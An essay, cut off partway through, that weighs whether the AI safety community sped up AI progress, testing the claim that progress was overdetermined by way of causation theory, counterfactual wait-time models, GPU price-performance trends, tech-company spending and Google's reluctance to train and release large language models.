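# Overdetermination as a defense against blame for speeding up AI

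## What is the AI safety community blamed for, and what must the defense show?

Artificial intelligence has improved very quickly since about 2012, and some of the people who contributed to that progress had warned for years that it might end in catastrophe. Critics say these people sped up what they feared. A common reply is that rapid progress was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. If so, progress would have been little different without this one small community. This historical dispute depends on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

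### The technology and the people

Most of the recent progress comes from deep learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Engineers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and run examples through it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, became the field's standard hardware because they can do thousands of these calculations at once. Researchers use the word "compute" for the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a magazine review of a book on AI risk, the largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs.

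Around 2020, researchers showed that language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, improve steadily when developers add parameters, data and compute, even without a new design. This approach, called scaling, made money one of the main requirements for progress. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

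The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers and donors who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them are rationalists, who gathered around the web forum LessWrong to study how to reason well, or effective altruists, who use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are critics of the community, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no single text unites it, though it has a central figure in Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Asterisk likewise calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field. The other person mentioned most often is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience in 2014.

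The community's boundary is harder to define. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the foundation Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders in the years before ChatGPT, and OpenAI as one of the new organizations of that period. If the community includes all of them, it can be blamed for more, and fewer outsiders could have done the same things in its place.

### The charge

The charge is that people who believed advanced AI might kill everyone helped found, fund and staff the companies now building it. Researchers there who described their work as alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, scaled up language models and developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Both contributed to ChatGPT, whose launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into the field and started a race among the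 labs. Powerful AI is therefore arriving sooner than it otherwise would have, leaving fewer years to learn how to control it.

The fullest current version of the charge comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. The opening essay of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes two leading AI companies that were founded in the name of alignment and started largely with the ideas, talent and money of people who cared about it. The second essay follows the research and ranks the launch of ChatGPT among the events that most accelerated AI. Salon (2024) had already made a narrower case against Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared extinction from a race to AGI. It said that, as an early investor in DeepMind, he played "a crucial role in sparking and fueling" that race.

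The usual argument for why a few years matter even if AI was coming anyway, given by a commenter on Ngo's opening essay, is that the economic benefits would all have arrived eventually, but an early arrival reduces "serial research time". This is the time available for thinking in which each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra staff cannot speed it up.

Ngo also has a second complaint. The community's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and by Ngo's account it mostly did the reverse. Ngo does not claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world, but the second essay concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power. Showing that progress was overdetermined would not answer this complaint, because people who bring about the opposite of what they intended have shown poor judgment even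 if the outcome was inevitable. The defense answers only the complaint about speed and should be judged on that.

### The defense and its four supports

One defender argued online in 2025 that the idea of powerful AI was already "in the groundwater" before Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about it. Introductory philosophy courses covered thinking machines. The Turing test was famous, and so was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Robot takeovers were common in science fiction, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already predicting when computers would match people. As neural networks improved, ambitious engineers would have tried to make them play Go or hold a conversation even if no one had written about superintelligence. Yudkowsky did introduce founders to funders, but on this view he was a catalyst at a time when many people were pursuing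 similar opportunities. Without those introductions, some other combination of people would have done something similar, perhaps a bit later or a bit less well.

The defender also allowed for some delay, guessing that in a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI in 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind where it is.

Four more specific points support this general picture. Chips kept getting cheaper relative to their speed, so many could afford a training run in 2020 that no one could have afforded in 2010. Large technology companies had the money for such runs and products that could use the results. The research field was growing, so, the argument goes, other scientists would soon have found the same methods. Finally, states compete, and a government that saw AI as a source of power would have funded it if companies had not.

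### Four claims in one sentence

"It would have happened anyway" can mean that AI as capable as today's would have arrived eventually, that it would have arrived by about the same date, that similar actors would have built it, or that it would have taken a similar form. People switch between these meanings within a paragraph, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The claim of eventual arrival is the easiest to defend, and few people in this argument deny it. The journalist Karen Hao comes closest. In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and says the enormous models and the race to build them could have arisen only there. Ngo shares much of Hao's complaint but thinks this goes too far, because Hao does not take the long growth in computing power seriously enough. Ngo, a leading critic of the community,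 still blames it while granting that large language models could have come from elsewhere, and the two positions are consistent.

The AI safety community is accused of making AI arrive sooner, so the defense must show that it would have arrived at about the same time anyway. If a system that appeared in 2022 would otherwise have appeared in 2026, whoever brought it forward took four years from everyone who needed them, even if someone would have built it eventually. The fact that AI was a familiar idea in 1997 is good reason to expect that somebody would build it, but it is little evidence of whether that would happen in 2022 or 2026. Critics of the groundwater argument say that solar and nuclear power both lost momentum for decades when the excitement and money went elsewhere. They also doubt that Microsoft and Facebook, if left to lead with the goals they had at the time, would have chosen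 to spend their money on language models.

Whether similar actors would have led is a separate question, and here the defense can be confused with another one. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes many profit-seeking companies or power-seeking governments competing to reach AGI first, with little time for long-term worries. It warns that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly slow those most capable of feeling shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This argument assumes that the existing leaders are better than their replacements would be, which conflicts with the claim that "others would have done just the same." A defender can hold both only by saying that the others were less careful but equally fast, and whether they were equally fast is in dispute.

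The technology could also have taken a different form. Ngo recalls that around 2018 and 2019, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds, and that the lab paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. If that approach had led for longer, researchers might still have reached AGI, but we can't assume it would have taken them the same amount of time.

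### Simultaneous causes and backup causes

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about outcomes that had more causes than were needed. The everyday test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have occurred without the act. David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in *Causation* (1973), in which one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

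Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. If either fire were absent, the house would still burn down just as soon. The but-for test therefore counts neither fire as a cause, even though the fires destroyed the house. This is true overdetermination, where it is correct to say of each fire that "it made no difference."

Now suppose that one fire burns the house down on Monday, and a second would have reached it on Thursday. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. The but-for test also clears Monday's fire if we ask whether the house would have burned that week, but not if we ask whether it would have been standing on Tuesday, since without Monday's fire the owner would have had the house for three more days.

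Two well-known accounts of causation count Monday's fire as a cause. Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000) considers when and how an event happens as well as whether it happens, so a fire that moves the burning from Thursday to Monday has an influence. *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), by the legal scholar Richard Wright, proposes the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually held and that together were sufficient for the outcome. Each of the simultaneous fires passes, since each was necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. Monday's fire also passes, but Thursday's fails because any set in which it burns the house must include a house still standing on Thursday, and the house had already burned down.

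In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl model causation with equations that describe how each event depends on others. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl allow certain facts to be held fixed while Suzy's throw is varied. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone never touched the bottle, the bottle stays intact when Suzy does not throw, so her throw counts as the actual cause.

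So the claim that "somebody else would have done it" is relevant to how much difference the AI safety community made, but it doesn't show that the community caused nothing. If somebody else would have done it later, part of the difference is that it happened sooner.

Under Wright's test, the four supports also don't look like separate sufficient causes. Cheap chips train nothing until someone buys them and knows how to use them, and a rich company with no promising method has nothing to scale. Chips, money and research look more like parts of a single sufficient set, and strict overdetermination would need more than one complete set. That set may also have needed people willing to stake a great deal on the belief that AGI was close enough to build, and critics say the community supplied them. Some defenders partly agree. They estimate that the community did a small share of all work on AI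 capabilities, but a considerably larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously. For the defense to hold, others outside the community must have held that belief, or been about to, and been able to get the chips, money and staff.

### How long the wait would have been

A small calculation shows how much "bound to happen" can differ from "bound to happen soon". Suppose the group that took a particular step, such as training the first very large language model, had not existed. Five other groups could take that step, each with an independent 30% chance of doing so in any given year.

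If each of the five groups has a 30% chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, and the expected wait is 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2 years. If each group's yearly chance is 5%, the chance that at least one acts falls to about 0.23 and the expected wait rises to about 4.4 years. In general, with *n* groups and a yearly chance *p* for each, the expected wait in years is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

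| Other groups | Yearly chance for each | Expected wait | Step taken within 2 years | Step taken within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 1.2 years | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.4 years | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 30% | 2.0 years | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.3 years | 19% | 87% |

The inputs are invented. With five groups, the step is nearly certain within twenty years at either rate, so a historian could truthfully call it inevitable in both cases. But the group that went first brought the step forward by over three years more in one case than in the other.

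The same calculation can be run backwards from the defender's guess of six months to a year. The table counts in whole years, so even a step in the first month counts as a one-year wait. If the step can instead come at any moment, an average wait of six months to a year implies that each of five independent groups had between an 18% and 33% chance of taking it each year. That may be right, but it is a fairly strong claim about five groups, and a general sense that interest in AI was widespread is not enough to support it.

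### When the backups share a belief

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the groups decide independently. Groups that read the same papers and hire from the same small pool are likely to hesitate together. Suppose the belief that scaling works is equally likely to catch on or not, and each of the five groups has a 30% chance a year if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The average chance is 17.5%, and five independent groups with that chance would take about 1.6 years. But the expected wait is 2.8 years, the average of 1.2 years if the belief catches on and 4.4 years if it doesn't.

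The defense is even weaker if the belief came from the community. Removing the community from history then removes one group from the race and also lowers the chance that each of the other groups would have stepped in. If that chance drops from 30% to 5%, the delay is 4.4 years, but an estimate based on the actual world, where the five groups were eager, would have been 1.2 years.

Ngo argues that something like this happened. Ngo supposes that the people who launched ChatGPT probably told themselves that someone else would do it if they did not, but argues that the most likely alternatives were also researchers who professed to care about alignment and justified their own work in the same way. Sam Altman used the same reasoning in an email to Elon Musk, quoted by Ngo, proposing what became OpenAI. "If it's going to happen anyway," Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google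 to do it first. Google by then owned DeepMind, whose founders had met an early backer through Yudkowsky. If three of the five backups in the table belong to the same community as the group that went first, the relevant rows are those for two groups.

Some rivals were outside the circle. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score of a model's capability. On this index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, drew level with OpenAI's o3. Between those dates, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry. Meta is probably the best candidate for an independent backup, since Yann LeCun, who co-founded its AI laboratory, never accepted the community's arguments. But all of these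 models came out well after ChatGPT had shown that the technology worked and that the public wanted it. They are good evidence of how fast a capable company can follow, but not of how soon one of them would have gone first. xAI is also a less independent example, because Musk had co-founded OpenAI.

Under preemption the backup never acts, so the record can lack evidence that would support the defense. A company that would have taken the step in 2023 may have cancelled its project or switched to copying after a rival took the step in 2022, leaving no trace that it would have done so. A shortage of visible runners-up is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Better evidence would be which chips outsiders had bought, what they had budgeted for, and how close their unpublished work was to the same step before the community's people acted.

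## Did cheaper chips make rapid progress inevitable?

Cheaper chips are the defense's best candidate for a cause of rapid progress that the AI safety community did not contribute to. GPU makers were competing to sell better graphics to video game players, and would have continued even if nobody had written about superintelligence. But the trend helps the defense only for the period when something outside AI was driving it, and only to the extent that compute grew because prices fell rather than because people spent more.

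### From video games to neural networks

Engineers built several chips specifically for neural networks in the 1990s. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, the breakthrough came instead from graphics cards (GPUs), which were cheap because video games are a huge and competitive market. A GPU could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

GPUs were at first hard to program for anything except graphics. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan et al., 2010) cites two attempts to run neural networks on them in 2005, both with modest speedups. In 2007 the GPU maker Nvidia produced the first version of CUDA, a programming language similar to C that let programmers use its chips for general computation. Its early users were mostly scientists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalls in *Accelerating AI with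 GPUs* that researchers were simulating molecules and galaxies on the company's chips before the AI field took them up around 2011. CUDA was an expensive bet, and according to a review of *The Thinking Machine*, a history of Nvidia, the company's results cast doubt on it for about a decade. Nvidia also showed little interest in neural networks, and around 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, sometimes couldn't get the company to answer his emails.

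Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had little help. DiMarco (2023), the computer science department's IT director, recalls in *Research Computing at Computer Science Toronto and the Rise of AI* that the group's first Nvidia GPU was a server model that cost many thousands of dollars, too expensive to buy in quantity. In 2009 the group tried gaming cards, which also ran CUDA and were cheap enough that it could buy several. Training ran about 30 times faster on them than on the department's ordinary processors.

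In 2012 two of Hinton's students won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, with a neural network called AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for games. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Working with a university's budget, they expected to do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", which is the purest form of the argument from cheaper chips.

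Other groups were close behind the Toronto students, or in some respects ahead. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that neural networks as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s, and that by 2012 researchers commonly trained large models on GPUs. Huang names teams at New York University and the Swiss AI Lab that were doing this, and a Stanford team that found 12 GPUs could match 2,000 ordinary processors. If the Toronto students had worked on something else, one of these teams would probably have made the same point within a year or two, so the defense looks sound for the start of the deep learning boom.

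### When AI began to shape the chips

Nvidia's software changed before its chips did. In 2013 Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher at the company, proposed that it support cuDNN, a set of programs for running deep learning on GPUs. According to the book review, the software team disliked the idea, and Catanzaro appealed to Huang. Catanzaro had been among the first to notice AI researchers buying up Nvidia's GPUs, and Fortune (2026) reports that this demand helped persuade Huang to put more of the company's effort into AI.

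The hardware followed in two steps, which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues trace in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but take half the memory and allow faster arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate the rounding. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers in a single step. From then on, the AI field itself partly drove the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores runs about eight times faster, on average, than 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubles about every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress.

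But it is hard to see how the AI safety community, a few hundred people worried about extinction, could have been responsible for more than a small fraction of AI companies' demand for chips. Huang lists Baidu, Google, Facebook and Microsoft as the first companies to adopt Nvidia's GPUs for deep learning. A defender can reasonably treat the chips of 2017 as a development that the community didn't drive, even if AI demand did.

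It is much harder to treat the growth in chips as an independent cause of AI progress after 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Inflation-adjusted spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Critics blame the community for ChatGPT's launch, among other things, so a defender who cites the later growth in chips as an independent cause is assuming that it would have happened without the community.

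### How fast chips became cheaper

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Researchers usually take a chip's peak speed from its specification sheet, divide it by the price, and fit an exponential curve to the results for many chips over time. They measure speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers had used in notable machine-learning systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a much wider interval. Epoch trusted the estimate of about 2.5 years more, because labs may have switched from middling cards to the best ones as their budgets grew, which would exaggerate the hardware's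 improvement. With data up to 2023, Epoch again found a doubling time of about 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs.

These estimates count each chip model once, however many units it sold. A newer Epoch AI series weights each chip by what buyers spent on it. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold during that first period, so the boom that followed ChatGPT came almost entirely from higher spending.

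Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They argue that earlier work gave too much weight to chips that few people used, and that some of it missed the contribution of Tensor Cores. They found that raw speed for 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. But launch prices also doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits, or doubling times of about 2.0 and 2.5 years. Two teams using different samples and methods arrived at nearly the same long-run rate.

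### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

Training compute has grown far faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5-fold a year.

Growth rates multiply, so the way to divide the credit is by logarithms. Take a doubling time of 2.2 years, which lies between Epoch's two long-run estimates and means that a dollar buys 37% more compute each year. A developer with a fixed budget could then grow its training runs by a factor of 1.37 a year. The actual factor was 5, which leaves 5 / 1.37, or about 3.65, for everything else. The share due to cheaper chips is

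ln 1.37 / ln 5 = 0.315 / 1.609 ≈ 20%.

| Measure of price-performance | Growth per year | Share of fivefold compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 33% | 18% |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs, data to 2023 | 39% | 21% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 17% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 21% |
| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 25% |

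Cheaper chips account for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, or a quarter at the most recent rate. That share hardly changes across Epoch AI's range for compute growth, which is 4 to 6 times a year. The measured growth in training cost gives nearly the same result. Higher spending accounts for ln 3.5 / ln 5, or about 78%, which leaves 22% for cheaper compute.

Older cost data support the defense better. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Compute was growing roughly 4.2 times a year, so spending would explain only about 60% of the growth and cheaper compute about 40%. The 40% partly reflects Google's use of its own chips, called TPUs, which cost it less than outsiders pay for GPUs. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, whose costs are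 uncertain, they found that costs grew about 2.9 times a year, which raises the share due to spending to about three quarters.

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three physical causes. Each year, developers trained on 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33%, and faster chips for 27%. The last figure probably overstates the contribution of better hardware, because faster chips usually cost more and this method ignores price. The other 73% came from decisions about how many chips to use and how long to run them.

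Those decisions have become very expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about a 90-fold rise. Three years of improvement at 49% a year would have let each dollar buy only 3.3 times as much compute.

A defender can reply that this calculation treats spending as independent of prices. Companies spent more partly because cheap chips had made the results good enough to be worth paying for, as with AlexNet. The objection is fair, and it means the 20% figure doesn't measure how much cheap chips mattered. Without them there might have been nothing to invest in. Extending the 37% trend back from 2022 to 2010 puts the price of GPT-4's hardware, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost $800 million to buy, at about $35 billion. It is hard to imagine anyone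 paying that for an untested idea. But the objection supports a weaker claim than the defense needs. Cheap chips made larger budgets attractive, but somebody still had to see this and act on it, which people can do early or late.

### What falling prices alone would have done

Suppose that nobody had raised their budget after GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $2 million and training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting energy and only the value that the hardware lost during training. A developer limited to GPT-3's budget would have had to wait for the price of GPT-4's compute to fall twentyfold. If compute per dollar grows 37% a year, that takes ln 20 / ln 1.37, or about 9.5 years from when GPT-4 was trained, so a model with GPT-4's compute would arrive in about 2032. At the faster rate of 49% a year, it would arrive in about 2030.

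As chips improved, researchers also found methods that get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods improve efficiency by a factor of about 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6, and that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35. Together, these make a given level of ability about four times cheaper each year, so a twentyfold fall in cost takes a little over two years. At that rate, a developer with GPT-3's budget could have matched GPT-4 in about 2025.

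This result is much better for the defense, but it relies mostly on research progress. It assumes that other people would have found the same methods just as fast without large training runs to test them on. The two-year delay would also have grown every year. When compute grows 5 times a year and methods improve 3 times a year, the combined gain is 15 times a year. If budgets had been frozen and training runs had not become longer, the gain would have been about 4 times a year, which is roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

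Frozen budgets are an extreme assumption. The large technology companies were already spending heavily on computing, and some of them would surely have raised their AI budgets at some point. The calculation shows only that falling chip prices alone can't account for the actual pace of progress, so the defense depends on what those companies would have chosen to do.

### Could someone have trained GPT-4 in 2020?

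Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model at GPT-4's level became available only around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If technology always follows the hardware this closely, nobody can have sped it up by much.

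The essay does not show the calculation, but the date is plausible if "available" means that Nvidia had sold enough chips in total. But a developer has to own or rent thousands of chips in one place, connect them with a fast network, and run them for months. In 2020 nobody was close to doing this on the necessary scale. Training GPT-3, the largest model of that year in Epoch AI's list of training costs, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 68 times as much.

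Nothing special happened to hardware prices in 2020. If GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million in 2022, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion two years earlier at the usual rate of improvement. A company willing to spend that much could have bought it in 2020, and one with a tenth of OpenAI's budget would have had to wait until about 2029. Every tenfold difference in budget shifts the date when a company could afford the hardware by about seven years, so we can't work out the date from Nvidia's revenue unless we know how much somebody was prepared to pay.

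Nvidia's sales also leave out Google's own chips. Google used 6,144 of them to train PaLM, a language model it published in April 2022. Counting them could only move the date of availability earlier, which would make the lag before GPT-4 longer than two years.

Even if the date is right, it answers a different question. The arrival of sufficient compute sets the earliest date at which anyone could have trained GPT-4. The defense needs the latest date by which somebody else would have done it. Two years passed between the supposed arrival of the compute and its use by OpenAI, and we can't tell from this how long the chips would have waited for another taker. (A long wait might also have led to a faster catch-up afterward, an effect known as hardware overhang.)

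Other companies' training runs are better evidence, and they are surprisingly favorable to the defense. PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-4's total, and Google published it seven months before ChatGPT came out. If Google had then increased its training compute at the industry's usual rate of fivefold a year, it would have reached GPT-4's total in about 16 months, around August 2023, only five months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google actually passed that total with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. But the fivefold trend includes OpenAI's own models and the spending that followed ChatGPT, so Google might have grown more slowly without them. PaLM also came two years after GPT-3, and OpenAI's example may have made Google more willing to train so large a model.

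## Would the large technology companies have paid for it anyway?

Since bigger budgets explain most of the growth in training compute, the defense works only if someone outside the AI safety community would have raised them anyway. The obvious candidates are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (called Facebook until 2021). By 2019 any of them could easily have afforded the largest training run in the world, but it is much less clear that they wanted to pay for one.

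### What the companies could afford

The 2019 figures below come from the companies' annual reports. Fitzgerald (2026) collected the 2026 forecasts in October for *Follow the CAPEX*. Capital spending means purchases of long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips.

| Company | Revenue, 2019 | Capital spending, 2019 | Expected capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $281 billion | $17 billion | $220 billion |
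| Google (Alphabet) | $162 billion | $24 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $126 billion | $14 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $71 billion | $15 billion | $135–145 billion |

The forecasts add up to at least $720 billion, about ten times the 2019 total. Most of that increase came after ChatGPT, so we can't infer from it what the companies would have done otherwise. The relevant figures are those from 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

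Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips used to develop GPT-3, including for experiments and failed attempts, lost about $4 million in value while OpenAI used them. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $4 million on capital goods every hour and a half. Buying the chips outright costs ten to a hundred times more, but Google already had large numbers of them. Even the $800 million of hardware that OpenAI later used to train GPT-4 equals about 3% of Alphabet's capital spending for 2019.

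Google had also shown that it would pay for big experiments. In 2017 DeepMind, by then part of Google, trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### What Google built on its own

Google began paying for neural networks well before OpenAI existed. Its engineers started a research group called Google Brain in 2011. In 2013 Larry Page, then chief executive, hired Ray Kurzweil, one of the futurists the defender cites, and Kurzweil began building chatbots there. Cottier and colleagues date Google's first TPU chip to May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's founding. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Elon Musk and the other founders started OpenAI partly in reaction to Google's growing strength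 in the field.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all later language models. Google followed it with BERT in 2018, which had 340 million parameters, and T5 in 2019, which had 11 billion. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project. Google described it in a 2020 paper as Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of online conversation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the team. They added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

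Microsoft was enlarging its models too. In February 2020 it announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as BERT, which Google had introduced 16 months earlier. Each company had built its model in-house. OpenAI had some influence even here, since it had published GPT-2 in early 2019, but the companies were clearly building bigger language models on their own initiative.

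GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about ten times larger than Turing-NLG. Gwern checked in late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was published, and found that no other organization had yet passed even Turing-NLG. This comparison leaves out models such as Google's GShard, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Five months is a short time to plan and train such a model, but if another company had already been about to take the same step independently, its model should have appeared around then.

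### Why Google did not go first

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3, because he thought OpenAI was probably duplicating work that Google would finish first. Google had more compute and employed the people who had invented the underlying technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

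After moving to Google, Luan learned why it hadn't beaten OpenAI. Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, and the price in credits rose with demand. Anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan believes Google would have won easily if it had simply given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

Luan has some reason to flatter OpenAI's way of working, but he is one of the few people who saw both organizations from the inside. His account supports the defense in one way, because it describes a capable and willing team at Google whose leader didn't need the AI safety community's encouragement. One decision by a senior manager could have started that team's work. But nobody made the decision in time, although Google had the transformer three years before GPT-3.

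Gwern's explanation at the time was that Google's managers didn't believe in scaling. Google Brain was too focused on practical uses to bet on it. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the brain's algorithms one at a time, and would spend heavily on an approach only after it had solved a hard problem. Gwern wrote that both had the money, hardware and staff but lacked "the courage of their convictions", and that more funding would not change this.

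Google disproved the last part within two years by training PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its managers could evidently be convinced to pay for a model that large, but by then OpenAI had published the result that would convince them.

### What Google would not release

Google was more reluctant to release language models than to train them. In 2020 the Meena team asked to release its chatbot outside the company, at least in the limited way that OpenAI had first released GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told reporters that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google experimented with this but didn't allow a public demonstration.

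In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that a year later the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA, but dropped the idea after his claim that it was sentient caused a controversy inside the company.

Managers gave another reason in December 2022, when employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Microsoft had been embarrassed in 2016 when users provoked its chatbot Tay into praising Hitler. People familiar with Google's thinking told Fox Business that Google executives also feared for the search-advertising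 business, which brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

These worries were about offensive or false answers and damage to the brand, and a large company would have had them whether or not anyone was writing about human extinction. They are a problem for the defense because, if Google had been the leader, the same managers would have decided when the public saw a chatbot, with less pressure from rivals.

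But the companies couldn't stop their staff from leaving. Although Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, they quit in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots in 2022. Frustrated researchers could also bring the technology to the public with money from outside investors.

Google also kept paying for research despite its caution. It went on to train PaLM while keeping LaMDA from the public, so its spending on large models before November 2022 didn't depend on having a product to sell. But spending on the scale of 2026 requires customers.

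### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Lawsuits have since made public much of the internal argument. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose those exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial, but it includes some frank emails.

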